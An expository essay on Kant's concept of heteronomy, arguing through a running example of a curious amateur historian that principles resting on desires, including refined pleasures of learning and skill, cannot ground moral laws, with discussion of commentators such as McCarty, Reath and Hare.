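# Why internally generated desires still count as heteronomy on Kant's view

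## What Kant means by heteronomy

In the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), heteronomy is the condition of a will that takes its law from something other than its own reason. Its opposite is autonomy, the property of a will that is a law to itself. Kant introduced the two terms together in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) to distinguish his account of morality from all earlier ones, and he restated the contrast as a series of theorems in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). References such as 4:441 give the volume and page of the Academy edition, the standard German edition of his works.

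The words *autonomy* and *heteronomy* combine the Greek *nomos* (law) with *autos* (self) and *heteros* (other). According to Richard McCarty's *Autonomy and Heteronomy* (2016), part of a web commentary on the *Groundwork*, autonomy was a strictly political word before Kant, used for a people that governs itself, free of conquest or colonisation. The political sense can mislead a modern reader, because a city that passes a bylaw simply because its citizens want it still governs itself, while a person who adopts a principle simply because it gets her what she wants does not, in Kant's sense, give herself a law. McCarty also points out that nobody expects two self-governing states to have the same constitution, yet Kant's self-governing persons all give themselves the same law.

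Suppose Ines grows curious about a bend in her town's main street and spends her free evenings trying to explain it. Nobody set her the question or pays her to answer it, so she appears to be directing herself. But if the principle she acts on rests on her interest in the answer, Kant counts that principle as heteronomous, just as he would if she were working for a fee.

### Kant's vocabulary

Kant holds that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its own representation of a law, that is, on a principle (4:412). He calls this capacity a *will*. A stone falls without any thought of the law of gravity, whereas Ines, when she goes to the town archive on Tuesday evenings, acts on the thought that old maps will show when the bend appeared, so she will go through them.

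A *maxim* is the principle a person actually acts on. Kant calls it "a subjective principle of action" in the older translation, *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals*, and adds that it reflects the conditions of the person who has it, often her ignorance or her inclinations (4:420–421). A *practical law* is a principle that holds for the will of every rational being, whatever that being happens to want. Kant illustrates the difference with a man whose maxim is to let no injury go unavenged. The man can live by it and still see that it is only his own maxim, and that as a rule for everyone it would contradict itself (5:19). Ines's maxim is something like "when a question about the town grips me, I give it my free evenings". There is nothing wrong with this maxim, but it is valid only for Ines and anyone else who happens to be gripped.

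A *determining ground* of the will is the reason a person adopts a principle. Every principle has a *matter*, the object the person wants to make real (5:21), and a *form*, which makes it fit or unfit to be a law for everyone. A principle is *material* if the person adopts it because they desire its object, and *formal* if they adopt it because it could be a law for everyone (4:427; 5:27).

Suppose Ines has borrowed a map from a collector and promised to return it by Friday, but on Friday she would like to keep it another week. She might return it so that the collector will lend her another. Her principle is then material, because it depends on her wanting maps for her research. Or she might return it because she cannot will that everyone should borrow on a promise and keep what they borrowed. In that case, the form of the principle determines her choice. An onlooker would see no difference,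 since the act and its immediate object, getting the map back to the collector, are the same in both cases.

An *inclination* is a habitual desire that depends on feeling. In a footnote, Kant describes it as the dependence of desire on sensations and remarks that it always shows a need (4:413). In the same footnote, he calls an interest *pathological* when a person takes it in an object because the object is agreeable. The word comes from the Greek *pathos*, what a person feels or undergoes, and does not imply disease here. A practical interest, by contrast, is an interest in the action itself and in its principle. Ines can take a practical interest in returning the map. Her interest in the history of the street is pathological if she is drawn by the pleasure of finding it out. Whether all curiosity fits that description is open to dispute, but hers is taken to fit it for now.

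### The two definitions

Kant writes that autonomy is the will's property of being a law to itself, "independently of all properties of the objects of volition" (4:440). Neither what a person wants nor what the wanted thing is like contributes to the law. Heteronomy results whenever the will looks for its law anywhere other than in the fitness of its maxims to be universal laws. In that case, "the object through its relation to the will gives the law to it" (4:441).

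An object gives laws only in a figurative sense, and Kant later explains how he thinks this happens (4:444). Ines by nature enjoys working things out, so the thought of knowing the street's history moves her. She then works out the means and arrives at the rule "I ought to learn to read the old handwriting, because I want to know why the street bends." Kant calls such a rule a hypothetical imperative because it binds a person only if she wants something else, in this case to know why the street bends. His own example is the rule against lying. Someone may follow it to keep a good name, or may hold that lying is wrong even where it would bring no disgrace (4:441). Only the second version is categorical, meaning that it binds without such a condition.

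This chain begins with a fact about Ines's constitution, which she can know only by experience. For this reason Kant says that nature is really giving the law. He calls the impulse "alien" in the same sentence in which he says that it works "by means of the subject's nature" (4:444). He sees no conflict between the two phrases, because *alien* here means that the impulse does not come from the will's own lawgiving, and even an impulse deeply rooted in a person's character can be alien in that sense. The result is heteronomy whether the object moves the will through inclination or reason presents it as an ideal, as in theories that ground morality on the pursuit of perfection.

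### Control, compulsion and borrowed goals

For Kant, a principle can be heteronomous even when no other person imposes it. In the passage where he introduces the term, he complains that earlier moralists saw people as subject to a law that did not arise from their own will, and so needed some interest to attach people to it, which might be "one's own interest or someone else's" (4:433). Ines's interest is entirely her own and still falls under the term. Kant also lists both the pursuit of one's own happiness and obedience to God's will among the heteronomous foundations of morality (4:441–443), although only obedience involves a second party. Conversely, if Ines returns the map because she could not will the opposite as a law, her principle is not heteronomous, even if the collector fixed Friday as the date.

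A heteronomous choice need not be compelled. Kant says that impulses of feeling affect human choice but do not determine it, so it is still free (5:32). He imagines a man who calls his lust irresistible, and asks whether the man would give in to it if he were to be hanged on a gallows outside the house immediately afterwards (5:30). The man would plainly control himself, but he would do it out of love of life, so one inclination would be checking another. His self-control would still be heteronomous, because it would rest on a desired object just as his lust did.

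If anything, heteronomous principles bind a person less than moral ones do. Kant observes that we can be "free from the precept if we give up the purpose", but that we cannot escape an unconditional command this way (4:420). If Ines lost interest in the street tomorrow, the rules about archives and handwriting would no longer apply to her, but she would still be bound by her promise to the collector.

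A person can set her own goals and still be heteronomous in Kant's sense. People often take "heteronomous" to mean "having no goals of one's own", which would exclude someone who picked her own question. But for Kant, the ability to set oneself an end distinguishes rational nature from the rest of nature (4:437), and people exercise it when they pursue money or old maps as much as when they do their duty. Autonomy does not require wanting nothing either, because every act of will has an object (5:34). Kant's example is the happiness of other people. One person makes it her goal because she has a sympathetic temperament, which not every rational being shares, while another makes it her goal because a maxim that left it out could not be a universal law. Both have made the same goal their own, but Kant calls the first case heteronomy because the goal rests on her temperament. Likewise, Ines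 chose her question, but her principle rests on the fact that such questions please her.

### Wills and principles, not single actions

Many writers on Kant would say that Ines acts heteronomously on Tuesdays, when she follows her curiosity, and autonomously on the Friday when she returns the map from duty. In *Creating the Kingdom of Ends* (1996), for example, Christine Korsgaard contrasts a person who acts heteronomously by paying taxes to avoid a penalty with one who pays because it is right. McCarty objects that Kant applied the two words to wills and principles, never to actions. He quotes Thomas Hill, who makes the same objection in *Dignity and Practical Reason in Kant's Moral Theory* (1992). Hill argues that the usage wrongly implies that people lack autonomy while they do wrong or merely follow "innocent desires".

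Korsgaard relies on the definition at 4:441. McCarty reads those lines as a statement about principles, since they introduce a survey of failed moral theories, though he concedes that Kant's wording is too unclear to be decisive. He argues that Kant doesn't need a class of heteronomous actions, because much earlier in the *Groundwork* he already distinguishes acting from duty from acting from inclination. Adding the class also raises a problem that Henry Sidgwick pressed in 1888. If autonomy is freedom, and wrong actions are heteronomous, then wrongdoers act unfreely and are not responsible for what they do.

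McCarty's case is good but not conclusive. In the second *Critique* Kant speaks of a heteronomy of the elective will, the power of choice, which arises whenever a desired object enters the law as its condition (5:33). That comes close to describing particular choices. But Kant faults the maxim there, and he does so "even though the resulting action may be conformable to the law". Kant's definition of autonomy also supports Hill and McCarty. He makes autonomy a property of the will and treats it as the ground of the dignity of every rational nature (4:436), which would be strange if people lost it whenever they did something for enjoyment.

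So Ines's Tuesday principle is heteronomous, but her autonomy is intact. Her visits to the archive are not a moral lapse, because Kant permits any action that can coexist with the autonomy of the will (4:439), and an evening with old maps easily can. He denies only that her interest can be the foundation of a duty, so she cannot conclude from it that she, or anyone, is bound to study streets. His proof that no principle resting on a desire could support such a claim is separate from his definition of heteronomy.

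### A wide sense and a narrow sense

Kant also uses "heteronomy" far more broadly. Early in the third section of the *Groundwork*, he calls natural necessity "a heteronomy of efficient causes" (4:446). An efficient cause is something that brings about an effect. One billiard ball, for example, moves another only because something has moved it first, and it does so under a law that it did not give itself. McCarty (2015), in *Freedom of the Will*, infers that all natural causes are heteronomous, including the tides.

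People, as parts of nature, are also heteronomous in this wide sense. Kant says that the existence of rational beings under empirically conditioned laws is, from the point of view of reason, heteronomy (5:43). Since he also holds that every event in time has a prior cause, everything Ines does, even returning the map from duty, is heteronomous in this sense when regarded purely as a natural event. She is autonomous when regarded as a rational being under laws of reason (4:452). These are two ways of regarding one person as a whole, and McCarty stresses that nobody moves from one condition to the other over time.

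In the narrow sense, only a will can be heteronomous, and it is so when it takes its principle from an object it desires. A billiard ball has no principles, so it cannot be heteronomous in this sense. Kant combines the two senses in one sentence of the second *Critique*, where he explains heteronomy of choice as dependence on the natural law that we follow some impulse or inclination. In that case, he says, the will gives itself only "the precept how rationally to follow pathological law" (5:33). Ines reasons a great deal about dates and handwriting, but always to satisfy a want that her reasoning did not produce.

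When Kant accuses a moral theory of heteronomy, he means heteronomy in the narrow sense. In the wide sense, the accusation would be pointless, because everything that happens in nature is heteronomous, whatever principle anyone acts on.

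## Why a principle that rests on a desire cannot be a law

In the first chapter of the second *Critique*, Kant tries to prove that no principle resting on a desire can become a practical law. He defines a law as a principle valid for every rational being, and works out what a principle would have to be like to meet that definition. He does not yet claim that any principle meets it.

For Kant, a law must be enough to settle the will before a person asks whether she can bring something about or how (5:20). He calls the advice to work and save in youth, so as not to be poor in old age, correct and important. He grants that reason gives it a kind of necessity, but one that depends on what the person wants and expects. She may have other money coming, not expect to grow old, or think she could manage on very little. The rule against making a deceitful promise does not depend on her plans in this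 way, because it concerns only what she wills, regardless of what she hopes to get by it (5:21).

### The two arguments of Theorem I

Kant states in Theorem I that any principle that presupposes a desired object as the determining ground of the will is empirical and cannot provide a practical law (5:21).

1. A person desires some object, and the desire comes before the rule. She adopts the rule only because she desires the object.
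2. What settles her choice is then the thought of the object, together with the relation to her through which that thought moves her to make the object real. Kant calls this relation pleasure in the reality of the object.
3. Nobody can tell from the mere thought of an object, before all experience, whether it will bring pleasure, displeasure or neither.
4. So what settles the choice is something that people can know only by experience.
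5. So the principle, which has this as its condition, is empirical too.

To conclude that an empirical principle cannot be a law, Kant needs the further premise that experience cannot establish necessity. He supplies it in the Preface, where he compares trying to derive necessity from experience to getting water from a pumice stone (5:12).

Premise 2 covers only the cases that premise 1 picks out, so it does not imply that people act only for pleasure. In a footnote to the Preface, Kant says that his definition of pleasure leaves open whether desire always rests on pleasure, or whether pleasure sometimes only follows once something else has determined the desire (5:9). Even in the cases the premise covers, "pleasure" is a broad term. Andrews Reath, in *Formal principles and the form of a law*, takes Kant to mean that an object's features give someone a reason only because they arouse her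 interest or answer to a disposition she already has. On that reading, the premise applies to a woman who wants a hospital for her town as much as to a man who wants his dinner.

Someone might object to premise 3 that she knows in advance that she will be pleased to get what she wants. Perhaps she does, but she cannot learn from this what she wants, and a rule of action needs a particular object.

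The second argument is that susceptibility to pleasure cannot hold "in the same way" (*in gleicher Art*) for all rational beings (*Kritik der praktischen Vernunft*, 1788, 5:21). The older translation has "in the same degree", which makes the claim weaker, because if beings differed only in degree, a defender of curiosity could reply that everyone likes learning a little. Kant means that a feeling one being has may have no counterpart in another, and he is speaking of all rational beings, of whom humans may be only one kind.

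### Why it is not a law even for the person who has the desire

Kant holds that a desire-based principle can serve as a maxim for the person who has the desire, but "not as a law even to him" (5:22), because it lacks objective necessity. It is therefore not even a private law, binding on that person alone.

A principle is a law because it holds necessarily, and its validity "for every rational being" follows from that. Ines's rule about learning old handwriting would not be a law even if it covered only her, because it lapses once she stops wondering about the street. Reath makes a similar point about reasons: a full statement of why someone should follow a material principle has to mention her interests, while a full statement of why she should follow a law does not.

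A person's desires also change too much to serve as laws for her. What she counts as happiness changes with her needs and feelings (5:25), and different inclinations prevail in her at different times (5:28). Suppose that one evening Ines's curiosity draws her out, but she also wants to stay in. If each desire could make a law for her, she would be under two contradictory laws, and whichever feeling was stronger that evening would decide between them.

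Kant also appeals to how people judge themselves. A man who has lost at cards may be annoyed at his folly, but a man who has won by cheating must despise himself as soon as he compares himself with the moral law (5:37). Violating a principle based on desire is at worst imprudent.

### A desire that every rational being shares

The argument from differing susceptibility has a weak point, because there may be some desire that all rational beings share. The strongest candidate is the desire for happiness, which Kant says every finite rational being necessarily has (5:25).

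Kant first answers that "happiness" is only a general name for whatever each person happens to want. Everyone wants to be happy, but what happiness consists in depends on each person's own feeling of pleasure and pain. People therefore agree mostly in words, and their agreement can hide a conflict. Kant recalls that Francis I of France pledged to wish for whatever his brother, the Emperor Charles V, wished for, when both wanted Milan (5:28).

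Kant then supposes that all finite rational beings agree on exactly which objects please and pain them, and even on the means of getting the one and avoiding the other. They still could not put forward self-love as a practical law, he argues, because "this unanimity itself would be only contingent" (5:26). He makes a similar argument about knowledge in the Preface, that universal assent does not prove a judgement objectively valid, whereas objective validity gives everyone a ground to assent (5:12–13). If every rational being loved learning, their maxims would have the same content, but that agreement would not make them laws.

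Kant allows that the shared desire could carry necessity in one way, if inclination forced the action on us as inevitably as we yawn when we see others yawn (5:26). But that necessity would be physical. Although people regularly yawn when others do, nobody ought to, and a person who doesn't has made no mistake. Practical necessity takes the form of an "ought" because it applies to beings who can fail to act as it requires (5:20). For a similar reason, Kant thinks it would be foolish to command people to seek their own happiness, since they will inevitably want it anyway (5:37).

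This reply fits some shared desires better than others. "Contingent" is a good word for a coincidence, but if beings were made so that they could not lack a desire for new knowledge, their agreement would be no accident. The comparison with yawning does not quite fit them either, because a being may be unable to get rid of a desire but still able to decline to act on it, as Kant thinks humans can with their inclinations (5:32).

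Kant can reply that even if these beings cannot help wanting knowledge, it does not follow that they ought to pursue it, any more than people ought to lose their tempers because they cannot help feeling angry. His standard also applies to every rational being, and one with a different constitution would lack the desire. Even the wish for happiness arises in finite beings because they have needs, whereas God is rational and has none. This reply therefore covers any desire that comes from a creature's particular constitution, however deeply rooted.

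Suppose that any being able to reason must, just because it reasons, want to know. Then premise 3 would fail, since we could tell without experience that such a being would want knowledge. Kant remarks that we call the rules of chemistry laws because we assume that deeper insight would let us know them a priori (5:26). A defender of curiosity could argue that a principle based on it should count as a law for the same reason. Kant rejects this because subjective practical principles rest, by an express condition, on subjective conditions of choice. His reply is partly a matter of definition. As Reath reads the theorem, it covers any interest that is not essential to rational capacity, even one that most of the species shares. It would not cover an essential interest, so Kant would need a separate argument that there is no such interest, or that it follows from the law instead of coming before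 it.

### What is left when the object is taken away

Kant concludes that only the form of a principle can make it a law, since its matter cannot. Theorem III states that a rational being can think of its maxims as universal laws only if they determine the will by their form and not by their matter (5:27). Kant argues by elimination. If the object of a principle is the determining ground of the will, the principle cannot be a law, by Theorem I. If no object is the determining ground, nothing remains of a law except its fitness to hold for everyone.

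Kant's example is a man whose maxim is to increase his fortune by every safe means. The man is holding a deposit, a sum left with him for safekeeping, and its owner has died without leaving any record of it. Kant says that a law permitting everyone to deny a deposit that nobody can prove would destroy itself, because there would then be no deposits (5:27). Greed therefore cannot be the basis of a law, since the maxim it leads to cannot hold for everyone.

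The elimination works only if there is no third option, and Kant has serious opponents whose views do not look like theories of desire. Reath lists philosophers who held that certain ends or values have a claim on every rational agent, such as perfection for Christian Wolff and the greatest happiness of all rational beings for Richard Cumberland. Janis Schaab, in *Kant on Autonomy of the Will*, adds W. D. Ross, who agreed with Kant that obligations bind us whatever we desire, but thought their source was the fundamental nature of the universe.

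On Schaab's reconstruction of Kant, neither the purpose of an action nor the kind of action it is can determine the will directly. An object can do so only through an inclination (4:400). Reath develops this point into a challenge to any theory that begins from what is good. The theorist can only present an end or value for our consideration, and those who take an interest in it have a reason to pursue it. To show everyone else that they ought to respond, the theorist needs a principle to which every rational agent is already committed, that is, a practical law. This challenge seems to succeed against Wolff and Cumberland. Ross could reply that seeing that an act is required just is seeing that one ought to respond, whatever one feels, and Theorem I by itself does not refute him.

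### Having an object and being conditioned by it

Kant applies these results to the will in Theorem IV, which states that autonomy is the only principle of moral laws and of the duties that conform to them, and that heteronomy of choice cannot ground any obligation (5:33). A will led by a desired object gives itself only precepts for following a law of nature.

Better reasoning about how to satisfy a desire does not turn a principle that rests on it into a law. Kant grants that the pursuit of happiness involves universal rules, such as how someone who would like to eat bread should devise a mill (5:26). But he classes these rules as theoretical, because they connect a cause with an effect and leave open whether anyone should want the effect. Someone with no desire for bread can still accept the rule about the mill.

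The theorem still allows the will to have objects. An object can belong to a maxim without being its condition, as when someone makes the happiness of others her goal without relying on sympathy. In the Remark that follows, Kant explains how that goal can enter a maxim (5:34). He cannot start from a need to see others happy, because he cannot assume such a need in every rational being, and "not at all in God".

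Kant starts from each finite being's wish for its own happiness. One person's maxim "I pursue my own happiness" is not a law. To give it the validity of a law, she has to restrict it so that it could hold for everyone, and Kant claims she can do this only by including the happiness of others. The form of law is then her reason for adding their happiness to her aims, and she need not already have wanted them to be happy.

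In the *Groundwork*, Kant admits that a law under which each person looked after himself and left the rest alone is conceivable, but argues that nobody could will it, because anyone who did would deprive himself of help that he will sometimes need (4:423). Although this argument mentions needs, Kant can still say that they are material on which the test operates, and that the reason for accepting the result is that the alternative fails as a law.

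### One maxim on two grounds

Suppose Ines adopts the maxim "I pursue whatever promises me new knowledge" because finding things out delights her.

Her case fits all the premises of Theorem I. Her delight comes before the maxim and is its condition. She knows about it from experience, since she once expected local history to bore her. Her neighbour may not share this delight, and her own may fade. The object of her desire, knowledge, is admirable, but that does not change the result.

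The word "whatever" causes a second problem. She could gain new knowledge by keeping the collector's map past Friday, but also by reading his private letters when he leaves the room. If everyone were permitted to keep what they had borrowed whenever they could still learn from it, lending would end, just as deposits would end if everyone were permitted to deny them. Kant describes a similar character in the second *Critique*, a steward who takes pleasure in enlarging his knowledge and in instructive company, and who is ready to use other people's money for these pursuits whenever he can do so undetected. Kant says that if someone recommended this steward to you, you would think the recommender was either mocking you or out of his mind (5:35).

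These two defects are separate. Ines can repair the second by adding "as long as I wrong nobody" to her maxim, which makes it permissible, and anyone can then agree to her acting on it. But she still holds the maxim because learning delights her, so it remains a material principle, and she cannot tell her neighbour that he ought to live by it.

Reath gives an example of the same aim resting on different grounds. A person first increases his knowledge of nature because he finds it stimulating. He then brings the same activity under the duty of natural perfection, and studies out of a commitment to make good use of his faculties. In the *Groundwork*, Kant derives that duty by asking whether a person could will, as a universal law, that people let their talents rust. Such a world could exist, but a rational being cannot will it, because he necessarily wills the development of faculties that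 serve him for all sorts of possible purposes (4:423).

If Ines adopts her aim in this way, much of her week looks the same. She still goes to the archive, and she may still enjoy it. But her maxim has changed slightly and now concerns developing her powers, with knowledge as one part of that. It still holds in a month when the archive bores her. It also gives her no special reason to study streets, since she could develop her powers by learning Greek, and her neighbour, who has the same duty, may take up the cello.

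A critic will ask whether "necessarily wills the development of his faculties" just describes a shared desire. If it meant that everyone enjoys being capable, Kant's own argument that even a unanimous desire cannot ground a law would defeat it. He has to mean that anyone who sets himself ends is committed to having the abilities those ends require, whatever he feels about them. This is a claim about what willing involves, and it is plausible for abilities in general, but it would not support a duty to pursue new knowledge as such.

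### What someone who denies practical laws can accept

Many philosophers think that there are no practical laws in Kant's sense, and that all reasons for action depend in the end on what people want or care about. They can still accept Theorem I, which is only the claim that desires cannot be the source of laws. In the remark that opens the chapter, Kant says that there are practical laws if pure reason can move the will by itself, and that otherwise all practical principles are mere maxims (5:19). Theorem I holds in both cases. These philosophers can also accept the reply about unanimity, because they are not trying to turn a widespread desire into a law. Kant says that it would be better to maintain that there are no practical laws, "but only counsels for the service of our desires", than to promote subjective principles to the rank of laws (5:26).

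The critic can also accept Theorem III if it is read conditionally, as saying that if anything were a law, it would be one through its form. Reath points out that the argument explains why desire-based principles lack necessity but not why formal ones have it. He fills this gap by treating a formal principle as a rule that people must follow to engage in an activity at all, much as anyone who thinks must follow the rules of logic. The moral law is then the rule for willing by reason alone. The critic can accept this too and still deny that anyone ever wills by reason alone.

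The critic has to reject Kant's claim that we are bound by a moral law. Kant offers no proof of this from anything more basic, and calls our consciousness of the law a fact of reason (5:31). He supports the claim with the case of a man whose prince orders him, on pain of immediate execution, to give false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could (5:30). Kant thinks the man knows this only because he is conscious that he ought to refuse. The critic will agree that people say such things, but attribute it to upbringing, or to a fear of shame that can outweigh the fear of death.

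For this critic, "heteronomous" still describes where a principle gets its hold on someone, but it is no longer a criticism, because every principle anyone acts on is heteronomous. Reath observes that empiricist moralists such as Hume would not be troubled to learn that their theories cannot ground strict necessity. Kant's argument counts against someone who grounds morality in a human desire, even a noble and universal one, and still claims that morality binds people whether or not they have that desire.

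## Why the pleasures of learning and skill are no exception

In Theorem II of the second *Critique*, Kant claims that material principles all belong to a single kind, because they "come under the general principle of self-love", the pursuit of one's own happiness (5:22). Someone who accepts that no desire can be the source of a law may still think that some desires rank above others, and that a person who loves learning is not out for herself in the way a glutton is. In his first remark on the theorem, Kant praises the pleasures of exercising one's powers and cultivating one's mind, but denies that they are an exception.

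### How Kant argues for Theorem II

Kant's proof begins with the pleasure a person takes in the thought that something exists, when that pleasure makes her want the thing. This pleasure depends on her susceptibility, meaning that she is made in such a way that the thing pleases her. Kant therefore assigns it to feeling, which relates an idea to the person who has it, and not to the understanding, which uses concepts to relate an idea to its object. If Ines goes to the archive because of this kind of pleasure, she is moved by the agreeableness she expects from finding out about the street.

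Kant then defines happiness as a rational being's consciousness of the agreeableness of life "uninterruptedly accompanying his whole existence". Self-love is the principle of making this happiness the supreme ground of one's choices. Material principles rest on expected agreeableness, and happiness consists of agreeableness, so Kant concludes that all material principles belong to self-love.

The last step passes quickly over the difference between one evening's enjoyment and the agreeableness of a whole life. People often pursue the first at the expense of the second, as Kant recognizes in the *Groundwork* when he describes a man with gout who eats and drinks what he likes and puts up with the consequences (4:399). The man acts on a material principle, but he does not seem to make his lifelong happiness the supreme ground of his choice.

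Theorem II makes better sense if "come under" expresses a looser relation. The objects of a person's desires are the material from which she builds her idea of a happy life. If she has to choose between two of them on the basis of her desires alone, the only other thing she can consider is how well each fits into that life. Pendlebury (2025), in *The Kantian's Desire*, explains the relation this way, calling happiness a "big end with little ends in it". The little ends are the objects of a person's inclinations, which she selects so that she can achieve them together and over time. The man with gout selected badly, but the dinner he chose was still one of the objects he had to select from.

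Kant's term "self-love" covers much more than vanity or greed. A man who helps others because their happiness pleases him acts on self-love in this sense. Vazquez (2025) stresses in *Kant's Rejection of Stoic Eudaimonism* that, on Kant's view, a heteronomous principle has an egoistic character even if it requires radical altruism. So Kant can class Ines's curiosity as self-love without calling her selfish in the ordinary sense.

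### The book and the hunt

In the first remark, Kant argues against philosophers, such as Christian Wolff and his followers, who distinguished a lower from a higher faculty of desire by the source of the idea that prompts a desire. A desire was lower if the idea came from the senses and higher if it came from the understanding. On this scheme, hunger is a lower desire, and Ines's wish to explain the bend in the street is a higher one.

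Kant is surprised that "men, otherwise acute" thought they could distinguish higher from lower desires by whether the idea of the desired object comes from the understanding or the senses (5:22–23). He argues that once a person chooses something for the pleasure she expects from it, only the amount of pleasure matters, not the source of her idea. He treats all such pleasures as one kind because people can know about them only by experience and because they all affect "one and the same vital force", which shows itself in desire. They can therefore differ only in degree. Otherwise, he adds, nobody could compare two of them in size and prefer the one that moves him more.

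Kant illustrates the comparison with a man who makes four choices (5:23). The man returns an instructive book unread to avoid missing a hunt, although he cannot get the book again. He leaves in the middle of a fine speech to avoid being late for dinner, and he leaves a rational conversation of a kind he otherwise values highly to take his place at the gaming table. Finally, he turns away a poor man, whom at other times he enjoys helping, because he has just enough money in his pocket for the theatre. Each time, he gives up a pleasure that educated people would call higher for one they would call lower. The last example involves the pleasure of helping someone, so Kant means his claim to hold for the pleasures of sympathy too.

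If expected agreeableness decides the man's choice, he needs to know only how great it is, how long it will last, how easily he can get it and how often he can repeat it. Jeremy Bentham published a similar but longer list the following year as a guide for legislators, whereas Kant is describing how someone chooses when he consults only his enjoyment. Kant compares such a person to someone who wants gold to spend and does not care whether it was dug from a mountain or washed out of sand, as long as everyone accepts it at the same value.

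The comparison with gold fits the man with the book if he chooses by the amount of enjoyment, but it does not prove that everyone who acts on a desire chooses that way. A geologist would care a great deal where the gold came from. Similarly, Ines wants to know why her street bends, and she would not regard an equally enjoyable novel as a substitute, even if it were easier to get and she could read it more often.

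The fact that people choose between two things doesn't prove that the things appeal to them in the same way. Kant himself accepts that people can choose between motives of different kinds. When a prince threatens to execute a man unless he gives false evidence, the man must choose between his love of life and the moral law, and Kant does not think the law is a larger pleasure. He can reply that the law sets the condition under which a person may follow inclinations, rather than being weighed against them. But he would then be conceding that people can choose between motives without a common measure, and an opponent may say the same of the choice between the book and the hunt.

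John Stuart Mill later rejected Kant's claim that pleasures differ only in degree. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that if people who know two pleasures well would not give up one of them for any quantity of the other, then the first is superior in quality. A scholar who would not give up reading for any number of hunts would be an example. Even if Mill is right, the scholar's principle would still be a material one, because his preference rests on what he finds when he tries both, and a different being might try both and prefer the hunt.

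### Pleasure in one's own powers

The refined pleasures are the hardest case for Kant. His examples are the pleasures of simply exercising our powers, of being conscious of our strength of mind when we overcome obstacles to our plans, and of cultivating our mental talents (5:24). He says that we are right to call these pleasures more refined because they are more in our power than others, they increase our capacity to enjoy them further instead of wearing out, and they cultivate us while they delight us.

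All of this applies to Ines when she learns to read the old handwriting. She needs no company or good weather for it, and she can practise at home on copies when the archive is closed. Someone who has eaten ten cakes does not want an eleventh, but Ines finds the eleventh deed more interesting than the first because she recognises the clerk's abbreviations and the names of the families. She also gains a skill. Her pleasure seems to have as strong a claim as any to a special place in an account of motives.

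Kant nevertheless denies that such pleasures determine the will other than through sense. They are possible only if there is already "a feeling for it implanted in us", and this feeling is the first condition of the satisfaction. The German phrase is *ein darauf in uns angelegtes Gefühl*. *Angelegt* comes from *anlegen*, to lay out or set up, and the related noun *Anlage* is Kant's usual word for a natural predisposition. Kant means a feeling that is part of how the person is constituted and that disposes her to enjoy this sort of thing. The German need not mean, as "implanted" might suggest, that somebody put the feeling there from outside.

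His argument depends on the difference between exercising a skill and enjoying it. Ines controls when and how she exercises her skill, but she does not control in the same way whether exercising it delights her. Suppose her neighbour learns the handwriting as quickly as she does and reads the same deeds without a mistake, but finds it tedious. They do the same intellectual work, so the work alone cannot explain why Ines wants to go on. Her desire to continue also depends on the fact that such work pleases her, and her reasoning did not produce that fact.

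Kant compares people who overlook this to ignorant dabblers in metaphysics, who imagine matter so fine, so "supersubtle", that they grow giddy and believe they have conceived of something spiritual that still takes up space. Matter is still matter however fine it is, and Kant thinks that a pleasure can likewise become more durable, more independent of circumstances and more improving without moving the will in a different way.

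The pleasures of learning are no exception even when people have shaped their own tastes. Ines expected local history to bore her and came to enjoy it by working at it, so the feeling that now moves her is partly her own achievement. Kant grants that refined pleasures increase our capacity for enjoyment. But the work could increase Ines's capacity only because she had some responsiveness to start with, and her neighbour may work just as hard without coming to enjoy the subject. Her reason for working at it also matters. If she hoped to gain a new enjoyment, her later desire depends on an earlier one. If she did it because she thought she ought to develop her abilities, her maxim never rested on the pleasure.

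A second objection is that an accomplishment pleases us only because we first think it good. *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 3, "Eudaemonism," Section 3.2.3*, a summary on the website Moral Apologetics, attributes this argument to Hare, along with the complaint that Kant never fits higher pleasures, such as reading great books, properly into his account of happiness. On Hare's view, Ines is delighted to have deciphered a deed because she already thinks that understanding the town's past is worth the trouble. Her delight would then result from her judgement, and Theorem I applies only where the desire comes first.

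Kant accepts this order in the case of virtue. Against philosophers who explain morality by the contentment that virtue brings, he replies that a person must already value duty before she can feel content at having done it (5:38). Hare in effect extends the point from virtue to accomplishment. Kant would then have to ask what Ines's judgement rests on. If she thinks the town's past is worth understanding because it interests her, the judgement rests on her susceptibility after all. If she thinks every rational being has reason to care about it, she is claiming the universal validity that Theorem I denies to desires, and she needs an argument for it. Hare's objection is strong against the claim that pleasure always comes first, but it does not by itself show that curiosity has the authority of a law.

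Working within Kant's psychology, Elizondo (2014) argues that at least some pleasures are rational by nature, so that moral activity is inherently pleasant. Kant can allow this, because he leaves open that pleasure may follow when something else determines the will. But he holds that reason does not work by means of a pleasure, "not even of pleasure in the law itself" (5:25). So Elizondo's claim limits the remark to pleasures that come before a principle. Whether the pleasure of understanding could arise from reason itself depends on whether reason has an interest of its own in knowledge.

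### Epicurus and the compromisers

Kant defends the ancient philosopher Epicurus, whose name had become a byword for bodily indulgence (5:24). He argues that anyone who says virtue moves the will only through the pleasure it promises cannot blame Epicurus for holding that this pleasure is of the same kind as the coarsest pleasures of the senses. Epicurus probably traced many pleasures to the use of the higher cognitive faculties, but he saw that they still supply the same kind of motive. Kant praises him for consistency, which he calls a philosopher's highest obligation, and contrasts him with Kant's own age, which he says prefers shallow compromises.

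Vazquez treats Christian Garve, a popular philosopher of Kant's time who regularly criticized him, as a clear example of such a compromiser. Garve held that all human conduct, including moral conduct, comes from the desire for happiness. But he rejected the Epicurean account of self-love and thought that happiness consists first of all in virtue and in developing characteristically human capacities. He could therefore praise learning and skill without reducing them to enjoyment. From Kant's point of view, a person who accepts Garve's account has a different idea of her happiness but still adopts her principles for the sake of it.

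Vazquez also discusses the Roman Stoic Seneca, who advised his reader not to count himself happy until all his joys arose from within himself. Seneca thought a wise person's joy comes only from the consciousness of his virtues. Such joy depends very little on luck or on other people. Kant allows that acting well can bring contentment, but he warns that people easily mistake this contentment, which results from reason's determining the will, for what determined it (5:116–117). If someone acts justly in order to enjoy the thought of her own justice, her principle is material even though the pleasure comes from her own mind.

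### The steward's good taste

Kant uses the example of a steward to show that refined tastes do not make a selfish man trustworthy (5:35). The person recommending the steward praises him for understanding his own interest thoroughly and never missing a chance to advance it. To show that this selfishness is not vulgar, the recommender adds that the man does not look for pleasure in making money or in coarse indulgence, and that he even enjoys helping the needy. Yet the steward will spend other people's money on his studies if nobody can find out.

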